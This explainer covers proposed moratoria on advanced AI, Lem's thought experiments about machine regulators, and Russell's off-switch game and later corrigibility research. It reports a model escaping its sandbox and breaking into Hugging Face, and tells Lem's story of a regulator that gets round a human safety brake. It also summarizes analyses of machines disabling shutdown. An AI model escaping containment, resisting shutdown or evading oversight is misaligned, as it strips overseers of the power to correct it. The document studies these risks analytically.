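# Calls for restraint on advanced AI: Lem, Russell, Hinton and the case for and against moratoria

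## What a moratorium on AI would stop

A moratorium on artificial intelligence (AI) is an agreed or imposed stop to a named activity in building or using AI, for a set time or until a stated condition is met. Researchers, company heads and campaigners have asked for several kinds since 2023, most visibly in open letters. A pause is meant to be short, and everyone expects work to resume afterwards. A prohibition, or ban, has no end date, and governments would lift it only on stated conditions, or never. Under pacing, developers carry on but limit how fast their models' capabilities advance. AI companies use this term themselves, as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did in its August 2026 statement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

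Many of these requests stem from a fear of loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The fear is greatest about superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task, which nobody has built yet. How dangerous it would be depends heavily on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend.

### How a frontier model is made

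A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It consists of a neural network, a vast web of simple calculating units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Programmers train the model on examples instead of writing its abilities in line by line. Whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does a little better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of this process.

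Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. They then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples, which gives it broad knowledge. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Both the chips and the amount of calculation they perform are usually called "compute". The need for compute is one reason so few organizations can compete, since building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training then makes the raw model useful. One method, reinforcement learning, rewards the outputs that developers want and penalizes the others, for instance by checking whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications.

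Developers then connect the model to other software, such as a chat window, web search or a filter for harmful requests, and deploy it. Deployment is internal when the company's own staff use the model and external when customers or the public do. A company can sell access while keeping the weights on its own machines, or publish the weights for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall them.

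A stop could apply at any of these stages. The best-known proposal targeted the earliest useful point, before a large training run begins. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, organized an open letter in March 2023. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the signatories wanted a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. Other AI research and the use of systems already on the market would continue.

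A developer can also stop partway through training. OpenAI did so in the summer of 2026, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed computing environment meant to contain it. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The next month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule would amount to a moratorium for any developer unable to produce the documentation.

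A moratorium could instead apply to deployment. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", the company also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The stricter rule makes sense because a model can do harm before release, as the sandbox escape showed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* likewise separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and assigns different protections to each.

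A moratorium on releases would not stop companies from using unreleased models internally. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, for work by AI agents and for generating data. It had no plans to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, quotes an Anthropic spokesperson: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

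### Danger, restraint and moratorium

Arguments about AI moratoria often fail to separate three claims: that advanced AI is dangerous, that people should restrain its development, and that a particular moratorium is the right restraint. Each needs its own support. The case for danger rests on how present systems behave and on reasoning about stronger ones. Justifying restraint also requires showing that slower development would make the outcome safer, and by enough to justify the drawbacks of delay. Justifying a particular moratorium requires showing that it would work, and would work better than pacing, compulsory testing or stronger safeguards.

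In August 2026, two leading companies disagreed about whether rising risks called for a slowdown. OpenAI slowed the release of a forthcoming model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical capabilities for cyberattack. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic also saw risks rising but said its most capable models needed no pause so long as the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. Both companies sell the models they were judging, so neither decision is strong evidence of what safety requires. Both positions are coherent, though, since one can think a technology dangerous and still think that safeguards address the danger better than a stop would. In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, took a position between these, calling for a voluntary slowdown across the industry together with mandatory safety rules (Kahn, *OpenAI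 details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026).

The same estimate of danger can lead to support for one moratorium and doubts about another. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* takes loss of control seriously and says that an effective slowdown would probably be good. The company expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It sees much less value in a pause by one laboratory, which could begin at once but would mainly change who is in front. If the least cautious developers caught up, everyone might end up less safe.

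People can support a moratorium without believing in superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute offered other grounds to readers who regarded human-level AI as hype. For example, it cited researchers who had shown in 2022 that a model meant to generate therapeutic drugs could instead generate new biochemical weapons. Someone persuaded by that example might want a moratorium only on certain biological models.

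### Six questions for any moratorium

A call to "stop AI" becomes a concrete proposal only when its supporters specify which activity would stop and above what threshold, who would have to stop, how long the moratorium would last, what condition would end it, and who would enforce it.

A pause in AI work often covers less than the headlines suggest. News reports described OpenAI's stop in summer 2026 as a pause in frontier training. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) states that the pause covered reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment and lasted two weeks. Some work resumed under stronger controls while other work stayed on hold. The pause was disruptive for the teams involved, but it was far from a halt to AI development.

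A threshold separates the dangerous cases from the ordinary ones. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute suggested using the total computation in a training run, saying that most researchers considered it a good proxy for a model's power. Compute has the advantage that developers can calculate it in advance, but it has since become a poorer proxy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that, from January 2025 on, improvements came increasingly from post-training and from extra computation while a model is in use, and less from making models larger. A threshold based only on pre-training compute would miss those gains. The alternative is a threshold based on capability, like the levels in OpenAI's framework, but developers would have to build most or all of a model before anyone could test whether it crossed the threshold.

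However a moratorium defines the work it forbids, developers can shift resources to work it permits. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted Astra to research environments with higher security. OpenAI reported that over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work it analyzed fell by 59.2 percent. Allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the loss. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 percent. They cover one week at one company, and the restriction was a security measure that was not intended to reduce total research. Still, they are a rare measurement of how computing power is reallocated when a rule forbids one use and permits others.

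A moratorium may apply to one company, every company in a country, or every developer in the world able to do the work. The 2023 proposal addressed what its organizers called a very small pool of actors. In response to worries about foreign rivals, they said six months was too short for anyone to catch up. That argument gets weaker as a moratorium gets longer. Anthropic argues that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions.

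A moratorium can end on a fixed date or when a condition is met. A date is clear, but it arrives whether or not anything has become safer, and the Future of Life Institute conceded that the governance measures it hoped for would take longer than its six months. The institute cited as a precedent the halt in experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material combined from different organisms, which scientists stopped over possible safety hazards. In 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California prohibited some experiments and wrote rules under which others could go ahead. Those rules, rather than a fixed date, ended the halt. The example shows that a research field can stop and start again, though it is weaker evidence about companies in a commercial race. Someone must also judge whether a condition has been met, and Anthropic asks that any credible pause specify what triggers it, what lifts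 it and who adjudicates. The length of a halt also matters because unused chips and methods may build up and allow a sudden jump when it ends, an effect known as overhang.

A developer, a national government or an international body can enforce a moratorium. OpenAI enforced its own pause and could have ended it at any time. Rivals who distrust each other need a way to check compliance, and Anthropic observes that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

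The effect of a moratorium depends heavily on which activity it forbids. Suppose a government orders every company on its territory to stop training models that use more compute than the largest one now on sale. The order lasts one year, and inspectors enforce it by visiting data centers. If the order instead forbade only the release of such models, with the same threshold, length and inspectors, a company could train a model ten times larger and use it all year for research to help design the next one. Customers would see no progress, but development would continue inside the company, and when the order lapsed, the company could release a much stronger model than the one it had first withheld. Someone who supported the training ban because they feared losing control of AI would have little reason to support the release ban.

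### AI at the end of 2026

The strongest models now work as agents. Given a goal, they plan, write and run code, and use other software for hours with little supervision. Anthropic reports that in the first half of 2026 METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, found that the company's Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. A growing share of this work is AI research, which brings closer recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) tracks this change inside the company. OpenAI's agents finished 46 percent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026),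 though researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. At Anthropic, Claude led 26 percent of research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, on an index that relies partly on Claude's own ratings. People still set the research priorities. Mills learned from more than two dozen sources that both companies also hold models far more powerful than those they have released. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had defeated mathematicians for more than 150 years. These models are not yet superintelligent, because they do not far surpass people in virtually every field, but the same sources describe them as difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. People inside both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to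 train new ones at all.

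## Stanisław Lem and other early writers on machines beyond human control

People worried about machines they could not control long before anyone had built one. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem (1921–2006), best known abroad for his science fiction novel *Solaris*, examined the problem in unusual detail in *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a long essay on where technology might lead. By his account, the best chess programs of the time played like average amateurs. The University of Minnesota Press published the first complete English translation, by Joanna Zylinska, only in 2013. Lem's official website, Lem.pl, quotes him comparing the book to a climbing guide to the Alps, whose author does not claim that every climber must reach every peak. He was describing paths he thought technology could take, without predicting that people would follow them all.

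### Machines that nobody understands

Lem took his vocabulary from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines, animals and societies, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener pioneered in the 1940s. One of its terms, "homeostat", means any system that keeps its vital quantities within the limits it needs to survive, despite changes around it. A warm-blooded animal is one, because its body corrects its own temperature. Lem treated economies and whole civilizations as homeostats too, which allowed him to ask what would happen if people let a machine do the correcting.

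An intelligence amplifier would do for thinking what a crane does for lifting. Lem, who credited the idea to the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, estimated that a machine that multiplied a person's intelligence as much as industrial machinery multiplies a worker's strength would have an IQ of 10,000. Building one is difficult because the designer has to make something more intelligent than himself. If he specifies in advance everything the machine is to do, his program limits its intelligence.

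Lem's way around this was the black box, a device whose inputs and outputs people can observe although nobody, including its builder, knows how it turns one into the other. He added that nobody would understand such a machine mainly because nobody would need to. In his example, experimenters put powdered iron into an aquarium of ciliates, single-celled organisms that swallow the iron with their food. A magnetic field outside the tank then changes how they swim. The field is the input and the swimming is the output, so the experimenters have a working system without understanding how the ciliates work. People use their own bodies in much the same way, since anyone can jump over a ditch without knowing the mathematics that the brain performs.

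Modern neural networks come close to this description. Lem expected the breakthrough to come from chemistry or living cells at least as much as from electronics. But he also saw promise in the perceptron, an early neural network that could recognize letters and digits.

Lem worried about machines that do what people built them to do. He rejected the usual fear that thinking machines would revolt, and wrote that if a machine ever developed a personality, it would be nothing like a human one. Stafford Beer, a British pioneer of cybernetics in management, had proposed an automatic "brain" for a steel mill that would keep the company in business through every change in prices and demand, while a board of owners made the general decisions. Lem replied that the brain would make moral decisions anyway, for instance by laying off workers whenever efficiency required it. If it had to consult the owners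 about every such consequence, it would no longer be regulating the mill by itself. Without consulting them, it might do its job so well that it bankrupted every competitor and brought down the national economy. Writing labor law into its program would protect the workers but might shift the harm to rival firms or foreign producers.

### The regulator and the safety brake

In "The Dangers of Electrocracy", Lem considered using a more powerful machine to keep the others in order. In his scenario, a government installs a black box to regulate the whole economy. Its program makes the lesser machines obey labor law, treat competitors fairly and reduce unemployment. The regulator learns from its mistakes, so it may put the country through several crises before it becomes good at its work, and even then it always acts on partial knowledge.

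Suppose the regulator has finally balanced the economy, and then calculates that population growth will lower the standard of living, perhaps next year or in thirty years. Its data include a report of a harmless chemical that leaves women able to conceive on only a few days a year. The regulator decides to add traces of the chemical to the water supply. The plan would work only in secret, because otherwise people would drink from rivers and wells. However, the builders have programmed the machine to publish every change it intends to make, and they have given a human advisory board a safety brake. The board sees the plan and stops it.

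The safeguard works up to this point, but Lem doubted that it would work for later proposals. Few would be so plainly objectionable, and most of the time the board would not know whether to use the brake. If it used the brake too often, the regulator would no longer regulate anything and society would fall into chaos. It is also unclear whose interests the board would represent. Lem's example was free health care in the United States, which President Kennedy had proposed and opponents had blocked.

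The regulator still has its original goal. After the board has halted it a few times, it encourages people to marry later or makes small families financially attractive. If births remain too high, it looks for a less direct method. Lem imagined a medicine against tooth decay that also causes a genetic mutation. The mutation is harmless by itself but lowers fertility when combined with another mutation, caused by a popular baldness remedy. The regulator has no information about genes and detects only that births fall as more people take the tooth medicine, so it promotes the medicine. It reports the correlation to the board, as its program requires. The board's scientists test the medicine on animals that have not been given the baldness remedy. They find no effect on fertility, and the regulator gets the result the board had refused to allow.

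In Lem's story, the machine disclosed all the information it had and the board investigated. Nobody lied, but neither the machine nor the board knew how the medicine worked. Lem insisted that the machine was neither cunning nor devilish. A century later, he suggested, people might find that their prosperity had come with a short tail on every sixth child, or with a general fall in intelligence, since clever people make a society harder to regulate.

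Lem admitted that the example was crude, and a competent board would have a better chance than he allowed. The regulator can exploit a correlation only after it appears in the data, and the board could examine the same data. If its scientists compared people who took one medicine, both or neither, they might well find the interaction that the animal tests missed. The brake would still be inadequate, because stopping an action does not change the goal behind it, and a capable machine will keep searching for actions nobody has thought to forbid. A machine designed to treat each halt as evidence that its goal was wrong would behave differently. Stuart Russell and his colleagues later analyzed this idea in the off-switch game.

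Lem concluded that people could hand government to a machine but should not. A machine regulator can choose only among the states that a society can reach. If some things are untouchable, such as private property, it may be able to keep the system stable only by force. It also need not tell people more than their own part in the system requires, whereas people want to know about the whole, so Lem expected machine rule to drift toward "cryptocracy", or government in secret. Societies also change their goals, so a regulator whose goals matched the public's at first may later work against them. Lem would have let machines handle limited economic and administrative tasks, and he was keen to use them to model society, but he wrote that the decision itself "should always remain in human hands."

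### Machines to check machines

Letting people make the final decisions achieves little if they cannot judge the machine's advice. Lem took up this problem in a later section, "Doubts and Antinomies". He rejected the comforting view that a machine might surpass people only as a mathematics teacher surpasses pupils, who could not have invented geometry but can follow it. A machine's theory of a whole society might take the form of equations too large for anyone to hold in mind. The time needed to read them also matters. A bacterium divides hundreds of times before a person could read a written version of the information it contains. The machine could simplify its theory by leaving parts out, but Lem feared that even the simplified version would be too complicated.

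Lem therefore asked, "how can one control what cannot be controlled?" One possible answer is to build rival machines that check one another, and Lem tested it by imagining a planned world economy. Machines coordinate production in each region, and human controllers have to settle the disputes when their plans sometimes conflict. The disputes are too complex for unaided people, so the controllers consult machines of their own. Those machines may give different answers even when none of them is faulty, because they work by approximation and weigh conflicting needs differently, just as several chess players facing the same opponent would play different games. A controller with two contradictory recommendations can ask another machine, but he cannot go on asking forever, and in the end he may as well toss a coin. If the machines agree, he merely carries the tape from one to the other. Lem saw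 no way out, because a coordinator that handles no more variables than a person can is not worth building, and a person cannot independently judge one that handles more.

This dilemma is somewhat oversimplified. People can often check an answer they could not have found, just as they can test a locksmith's key without knowing how to make one. Disagreement between machines can also show the controllers where to wait or choose the option that is easiest to reverse. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if the machines share the same errors. But these remedies are weak in Lem's example, because nobody can check an economic plan by inspecting it, its worst effects may take decades to appear, and somebody has to run the economy in the meantime.

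Lem ended with a machine that has no power and only gives advice, which people are free to reject. Whenever they reject it, the outcome is worse than if they had followed it, and Lem wrote that after several painful lessons humanity might turn into a well-behaved child. Strictly speaking, people still have control because they could switch the machine off at any time, but they no longer have a good reason to.

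### What refusal would cost

In the same book, Lem made a case against refusing to build such machines, starting from the growth of science. He reported that the number of scientists was doubling every ten years, but the number of discoveries only every thirty. If the trend continued, everyone on Earth would be a scientist in about fifty years, so growth had to slow down. He expected the slowdown within 30 to 70 years, between about 1994 and 2034. Civilization would then reach an "information barrier", where there is more to investigate than there are people to investigate it.

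Lem used a lottery with a million tickets and a thousand prizes to argue against dropping only the less important research. A group that buys every ticket wins every prize, he reasoned, but a group that buys half of them may win nothing. Taken literally this is wrong, because half the tickets would almost certainly win about half the prizes. The comparison works better for the few discoveries on which much else depends. Nobody knew in advance that penicillin would be one of them, and a planner choosing which fields to close could easily have closed the one that led to it.

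Lem described what follows as a game between civilization and nature. A civilization wins by finding ways to acquire knowledge without limit. It could build ever greater intelligence amplifiers, which would soon surpass human scientists, or set up an "information farm" that produces knowledge without any brain, as evolution produces organisms. Using many artificial scientists who work in the traditional way would only postpone the crisis. A civilization can also play for a draw by enclosing itself in an artificial world it has built. It loses if it abandons one field of research after another, becoming vulnerable to whatever it no longer studies, and it may end up restricting births and the choice of profession. Lem blamed such a defeat on failing to use cybernetics or misusing it.

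Nautilus' *The Book No One Read* (2014) reads this as an argument that some form of human obsolescence is unavoidable if technological civilization is to escape decay. Lem was more careful. He expressly denied predicting the fall of civilization, and he thought a society that lost the game might rise and fall repeatedly for hundreds of years. He also claimed that slower technological growth would bring decline, but he based this on the birth rate of the early 1960s, which has since fallen a great deal. The argument still counts against a long moratorium on AI research, since nobody can list the discoveries a society forgoes by not looking for them.

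In Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981), the Pentagon commissions a supercomputer as its "Ultimate Strategist", to command American forces in a total war (Bereś 2015, *Potwór z Massachusetts*). Golem loses interest in strategy and instead lectures its makers on evolution and the human mind. It predicts that people will eventually give up their natural form, since "in casting off man, man will save himself". Nautilus takes this prophecy to be Lem's own. That may be right, but the speaker is a superhuman machine that has refused the work people built it for, so readers may reasonably question how far to trust its advice.

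### Whether Lem asked for a halt

The *Summa* contains the text of a ban on building or using coordinating machines that process so much information that a human controller cannot assess the results. Brzostek (2018), in *Lęk przed maszyną i lęk (z) maszyny*, presents this decree as Lem's attempt to design a law for the future. But Lem wrote immediately after it, "This is pure fiction, though," because he thought a growing economy would require more and more coordinators until they passed the limits of human ability.

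Brzostek discusses a comic story by Lem that shows the same pressure. Two washing machine manufacturers compete for customers. One brings out a model that embroiders sonnets, and the other responds with one that keeps the family conversation going during breaks in the television program. Several improvements later, the machines no longer wash anything, and some of them are laying the foundations of their own electrified civilization, an outcome neither company wanted.

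Two other passages in the *Summa* resemble pleas for restraint but are not. In "Several Naïve Questions" Lem imagined people saying "Enough!" and stopping technology to save human labor, which he called a peculiar way to use their freedom. "Scylla and Charybdis: On Restraint" is about how to speculate without drowning in the unsettled disputes of physics and mathematics or lapsing into shallow talk about omnipotence, where anyone can say anything. The restraint Lem recommended was to give up certain ultimate questions and get on with designing. Czapliński (2001), in *Stanisław Lem*, cites the chapter containing this section as an early call for self-limitation in scientific exploration. That reading is hard to reconcile with Lem's insistence, in the same passage, that people who do not set off will not get anywhere.

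Lem became more pessimistic. In 1996, in a passage that Brzostek quotes, he defined a "technological trap" as a new technology whose harm nobody can see at first and which is irreversible by the time it has gathered momentum. Its supposed benefits then turn into a catastrophe that people recognize more and more clearly but find harder and harder to hold back. One of his examples was antibiotics, to which microbes had evolved resistance. Czapliński believes that Lem, after decades of urging people to limit themselves and to think about brakes on development, concluded that it was too late. In a 2000 newspaper interview that Czapliński quotes, Lem said that nobody can take back an invention, that robots were making ever better robots, and that there was no stopping it.

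Urging self-limitation is weaker than asking for a halt, and in the late passages these two critics quote, Lem asked for neither a pause nor a ban. On this evidence he was not an advocate of a moratorium. He was not a complete fatalist either, at least in 1964, when he wrote that people could undoubtedly speed up or slow down technological development and gave the Moon landing budget as an example. His technological trap is a problem for anyone who wants a halt, because a society would have to stop a technology before it could see the reason to.

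### Four writers who proposed giving something up

In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, published a letter called "Darwin Among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. He argued that machines were evolving much faster than people and would become their masters, and he called for all machines to be destroyed. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), the people of an imaginary country adopt a more moderate policy. A scholar persuades them that the danger lies in how fast machines are changing, and that they should destroy the more advanced ones even though these are still harmless. After years of argument about whether to spare a mangle used by washerwomen, they destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years, a limit just long enough to include the mangle. Butler was writing satire, but people setting the threshold for a real moratorium would face a similar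 dispute.

In "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", published in *Science* in 1960, Norbert Wiener attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that its makers can therefore always step in. A program that learned to play checkers could already beat the man who wrote it. Wiener worried more about speed, since a machine may finish acting before people understand enough to intervene. They would then have to be sure beforehand that the purpose they had given it was the one they really wanted. Wiener still wanted to keep the machines. Lem knew his warnings and cited them in the *Summa*.

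Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued on moral grounds that computers should not do work that calls for respect, understanding and love between people, such as psychotherapy, even if they became able to do it. He also wanted researchers to avoid applications with irreversible and partly unforeseeable side effects, unless the applications met a pressing human need. One of his examples was automatic speech recognition, now an ordinary feature of telephones, which he feared governments would use for surveillance.

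Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, came closest to proposing a modern prohibition. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in *Wired* in April 2000, he called for "relinquishment", meaning an end to the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge in genetics, robotics and nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. He feared that the products of these fields might copy themselves. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and large facilities, but a self-replicating machine or organism could spread because of a single accident or malicious person. Joy was encouraged that the United States had given up biological weapons. He accepted that relinquishment would need inspections intrusive enough to conflict with privacy and trade secrets, and he asked scientists to adopt a strict code of conduct and report colleagues who broke it. He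 did not specify exactly which research should stop or what conditions would allow it to resume.

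## Stuart Russell: safety must be shown first

Stuart Russell, a British-born computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed that developers may go ahead once they have shown that their system is safe, a condition that Joy left out. He wrote the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), with Peter Norvig, and founded a research center on AI safety at Berkeley in 2016. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) argues that researchers have been designing intelligent machines the wrong way. If he is right, a pause spent refining the same design would achieve little.

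### The trouble with fixed objectives

*Human Compatible* compares people who build superhuman machines to the ancestors of gorillas. About ten million years ago, those apes accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans, and gorillas' survival now depends on what humans decide. Russell calls this the gorilla problem. The comparison shows that greater intelligence brings power. But unlike those apes, people can choose what kind of machine to build, so Russell looks for the danger in how engineers give machines their goals.

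In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, a person specifies an objective, such as winning a chess game or reaching the airport, and the machine works out how to achieve it. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report on an interview he gave that October, relays his explanation that this worked for so long because machines could do so little. If a laboratory robot that can only roll around a building is told to go to the elevator, greet a visitor and bring him back, a person can foresee nearly everything that might go wrong. A machine with far more options, acting in the world at large, may meet the objective in a way nobody foresaw.

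Russell calls the danger of giving a machine an incomplete objective the King Midas problem. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food and family turned to gold too. A machine gives no weight to whatever its objective omits, and a more capable machine can sacrifice more of it. Almost any fixed objective also gives a machine a reason to stay switched on. In Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee cannot do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even if it has no survival instinct.

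Current models fit this picture only partly. A chatbot that has learned from billions of pages of human writing can tell that someone who asks for coffee does not want the other customers pushed aside. But a model can know what people want without acting on it, and reinforcement learning often rewards a fixed result, such as a correct answer. Gardels recounts in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* that an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in mid-2026. OpenAI later ran a test that tempted a model to cheat on hard problems, which the newsletter Transformer describes as essentially recreating the conditions behind the break-in. The break-in is close to what Russell feared, although a single incident cannot show how common such behavior is.

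*Human Compatible* offers three principles for a different design. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences, it begins uncertain about what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behavior. "Preferences" here covers everything a person cares about in how the future might go. The machine learns that people like coffee from what they choose, say and avoid, without coming to like coffee itself. When it cannot tell whether people would mind an action, it has a reason to ask first.

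Russell acknowledges that people act irrationally, change their minds and want incompatible things. In November 2026 he proposed that a machine lacking information should put humanity's interests ahead of its user's, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026). This rule would stop a machine from helping one person harm many others, but it does not settle how to weigh the conflicting wishes of eight billion people.

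### The off-switch game

In a short mathematical paper, *The Off-Switch Game*, Russell and three co-authors worked out when such a machine would let people switch it off (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). They imagine a robot considering an action without knowing how much good or harm it would do a person. The robot can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, or defer to her by telling her what it intends and waiting while she either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for her, and she knows better than it does what that is.

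Suppose that the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3.

| The robot's choice | If the action is good (70%) | If the action is harmful (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | +1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to an informed person | +10 | 0 | +7 |

A standard machine would calculate that acting is worth +1 on average and go ahead, treating the off switch only as an obstacle. The uncertain robot does better by deferring to the person, because she blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. Her veto is worth 6 points on average, the harm it prevents (0.3 × 20). Lem's economic regulator responded to its safety brake by looking for another route to the same goal, whereas this robot would take the press of the switch as evidence that it had misjudged what the person wanted.

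Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds generally. If the person always chooses correctly, the robot never gains by disabling the switch. If the robot also thinks the action could turn out good or bad, it strictly prefers to leave the switch working, even if it is nearly certain that the action is good.

Real people make mistakes, so suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or harmful. The action is good in 70 percent of cases, and blocking it loses 10 points, for an average loss of 7e. It is harmful in the other 30 percent, and allowing it loses 20 points, for an average loss of 6e. Deferring is then worth 7 − 13e, which exceeds the +1 from acting only when e is below 6/13, or about 0.46, so with these numbers the person's judgment has to be only slightly better than a coin toss.

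The margin is much narrower when the robot has good reason to be confident and the person has poor judgment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is far better placed than the toddler to decide what it should do, so nobody would want it to show the child an off switch.

The original paper assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which is doubtful for complicated decisions like those facing Lem's advisory board. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removed this assumption and showed that, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The basic tradeoff between the robot's uncertainty and the person's reliability remains.

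Designers cannot solve the problem just by making the robot very unsure of itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the facts justify is easier to correct but less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from. A company selling robots would therefore have a reason to make them more confident.

### When the machine stops deferring

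*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adopts Nate Soares and colleagues' definition of a corrigible machine as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". The robot in the off-switch game is corrigible only because it is uncertain, and it becomes less uncertain as it learns. Suppose it has observed the person long enough to be 99 percent sure that the same action is good. Acting at once is now worth 9.7 on average, and deferring to a person with error rate e is worth 9.9 − 10.1e. The robot will therefore overrule anyone who errs more than about 2 percent of the time, including a person who is right 95 percent of the time.

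Once a machine has learned all it can from people, it no longer has a reason to let them correct it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and which has long warned about uncontrollable AI, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. In the 2016 game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources might disable the switch first, then learn what it needs and decide for itself.

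Defenders of Russell's approach reply that a machine that has really learned what people want does them no harm by overruling their mistakes. This is a good answer when the machine's confidence is justified, but a machine can be uncertain about people's wishes and still be badly wrong about them. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the dispute between MIRI and Russell's center, describes a hypothetical AI that means to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color and is unsure only about the color. It could defer to people on that question and still destroy everything they value.

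*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how small a mistake can cause this. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the mathematical framework behind the off-switch game. A machine can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky action equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on a fact about the person's preferences that only the person knows. In one case out of ten, a programmer's sign error makes the machine value the −50 outcome at +54. Both 2 and 54 exceed 1, so the faulty machine prefers the risky action whatever the person's preferences are, and no instruction can change its choice.

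In 5 percent of cases the faulty code coincides with the harmful outcome, which lowers the average score by 2.5 points. The other cases cannot make up for this loss, because nothing in the game is worth more than 2 points. Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty machine ignores it. The machine is still uncertain about the person, but it does not allow for an error in its own reward function.

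Carey then tried the obvious repairs. If engineers hard-wire the machine to obey the switch, the person can order the safe action, shut down any machine that disobeys and gain 0.9 points on average. This fails if the machine finds a way to avoid the situation in which the switch works. A large reward for shutting down makes the healthy machines shut down too, so nobody gains anything. A reward that leaves the machine indifferent to shutdown fails if avoiding the switch brings even a trivial benefit.

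Carey accepts that the theorem holds when the machine has the right model of human preferences. Designers could get closer to such a model by having the machine consider more possibilities, including errors in its own code. But reasoning about every possible set of values takes far too much computation, so real systems would need approximations, which could contain their own errors. Carey prefers a shutdown mechanism that depends only on one small, verifiable module. Adding one to a machine of Russell's kind would be prudent, though engineers would still have to stop the machine from avoiding it.

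*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies a limit that remains even when the machine has the right list of possible goals. Suppose someone either likes only coffee or likes coffee and tea equally, and the machine assigns these two possibilities equal probability. If it sees the person take coffee, the probability that they like only coffee rises only to two thirds, because someone who likes both equally would also take coffee half the time. The paper studies a remedy in which people choose actions partly to inform the machine, and the machine interprets them that way.

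Russell's case against fixed objectives is stronger than his case for his proposed replacement. The off-switch game shows that a machine could have a reason to accept correction, which the standard model does not provide, but the result holds only if the machine's model of people is roughly accurate. It also offers little reassurance about current AI systems, since companies do not build them to maximize an uncertain estimate of human preferences.

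### From a pause to proof

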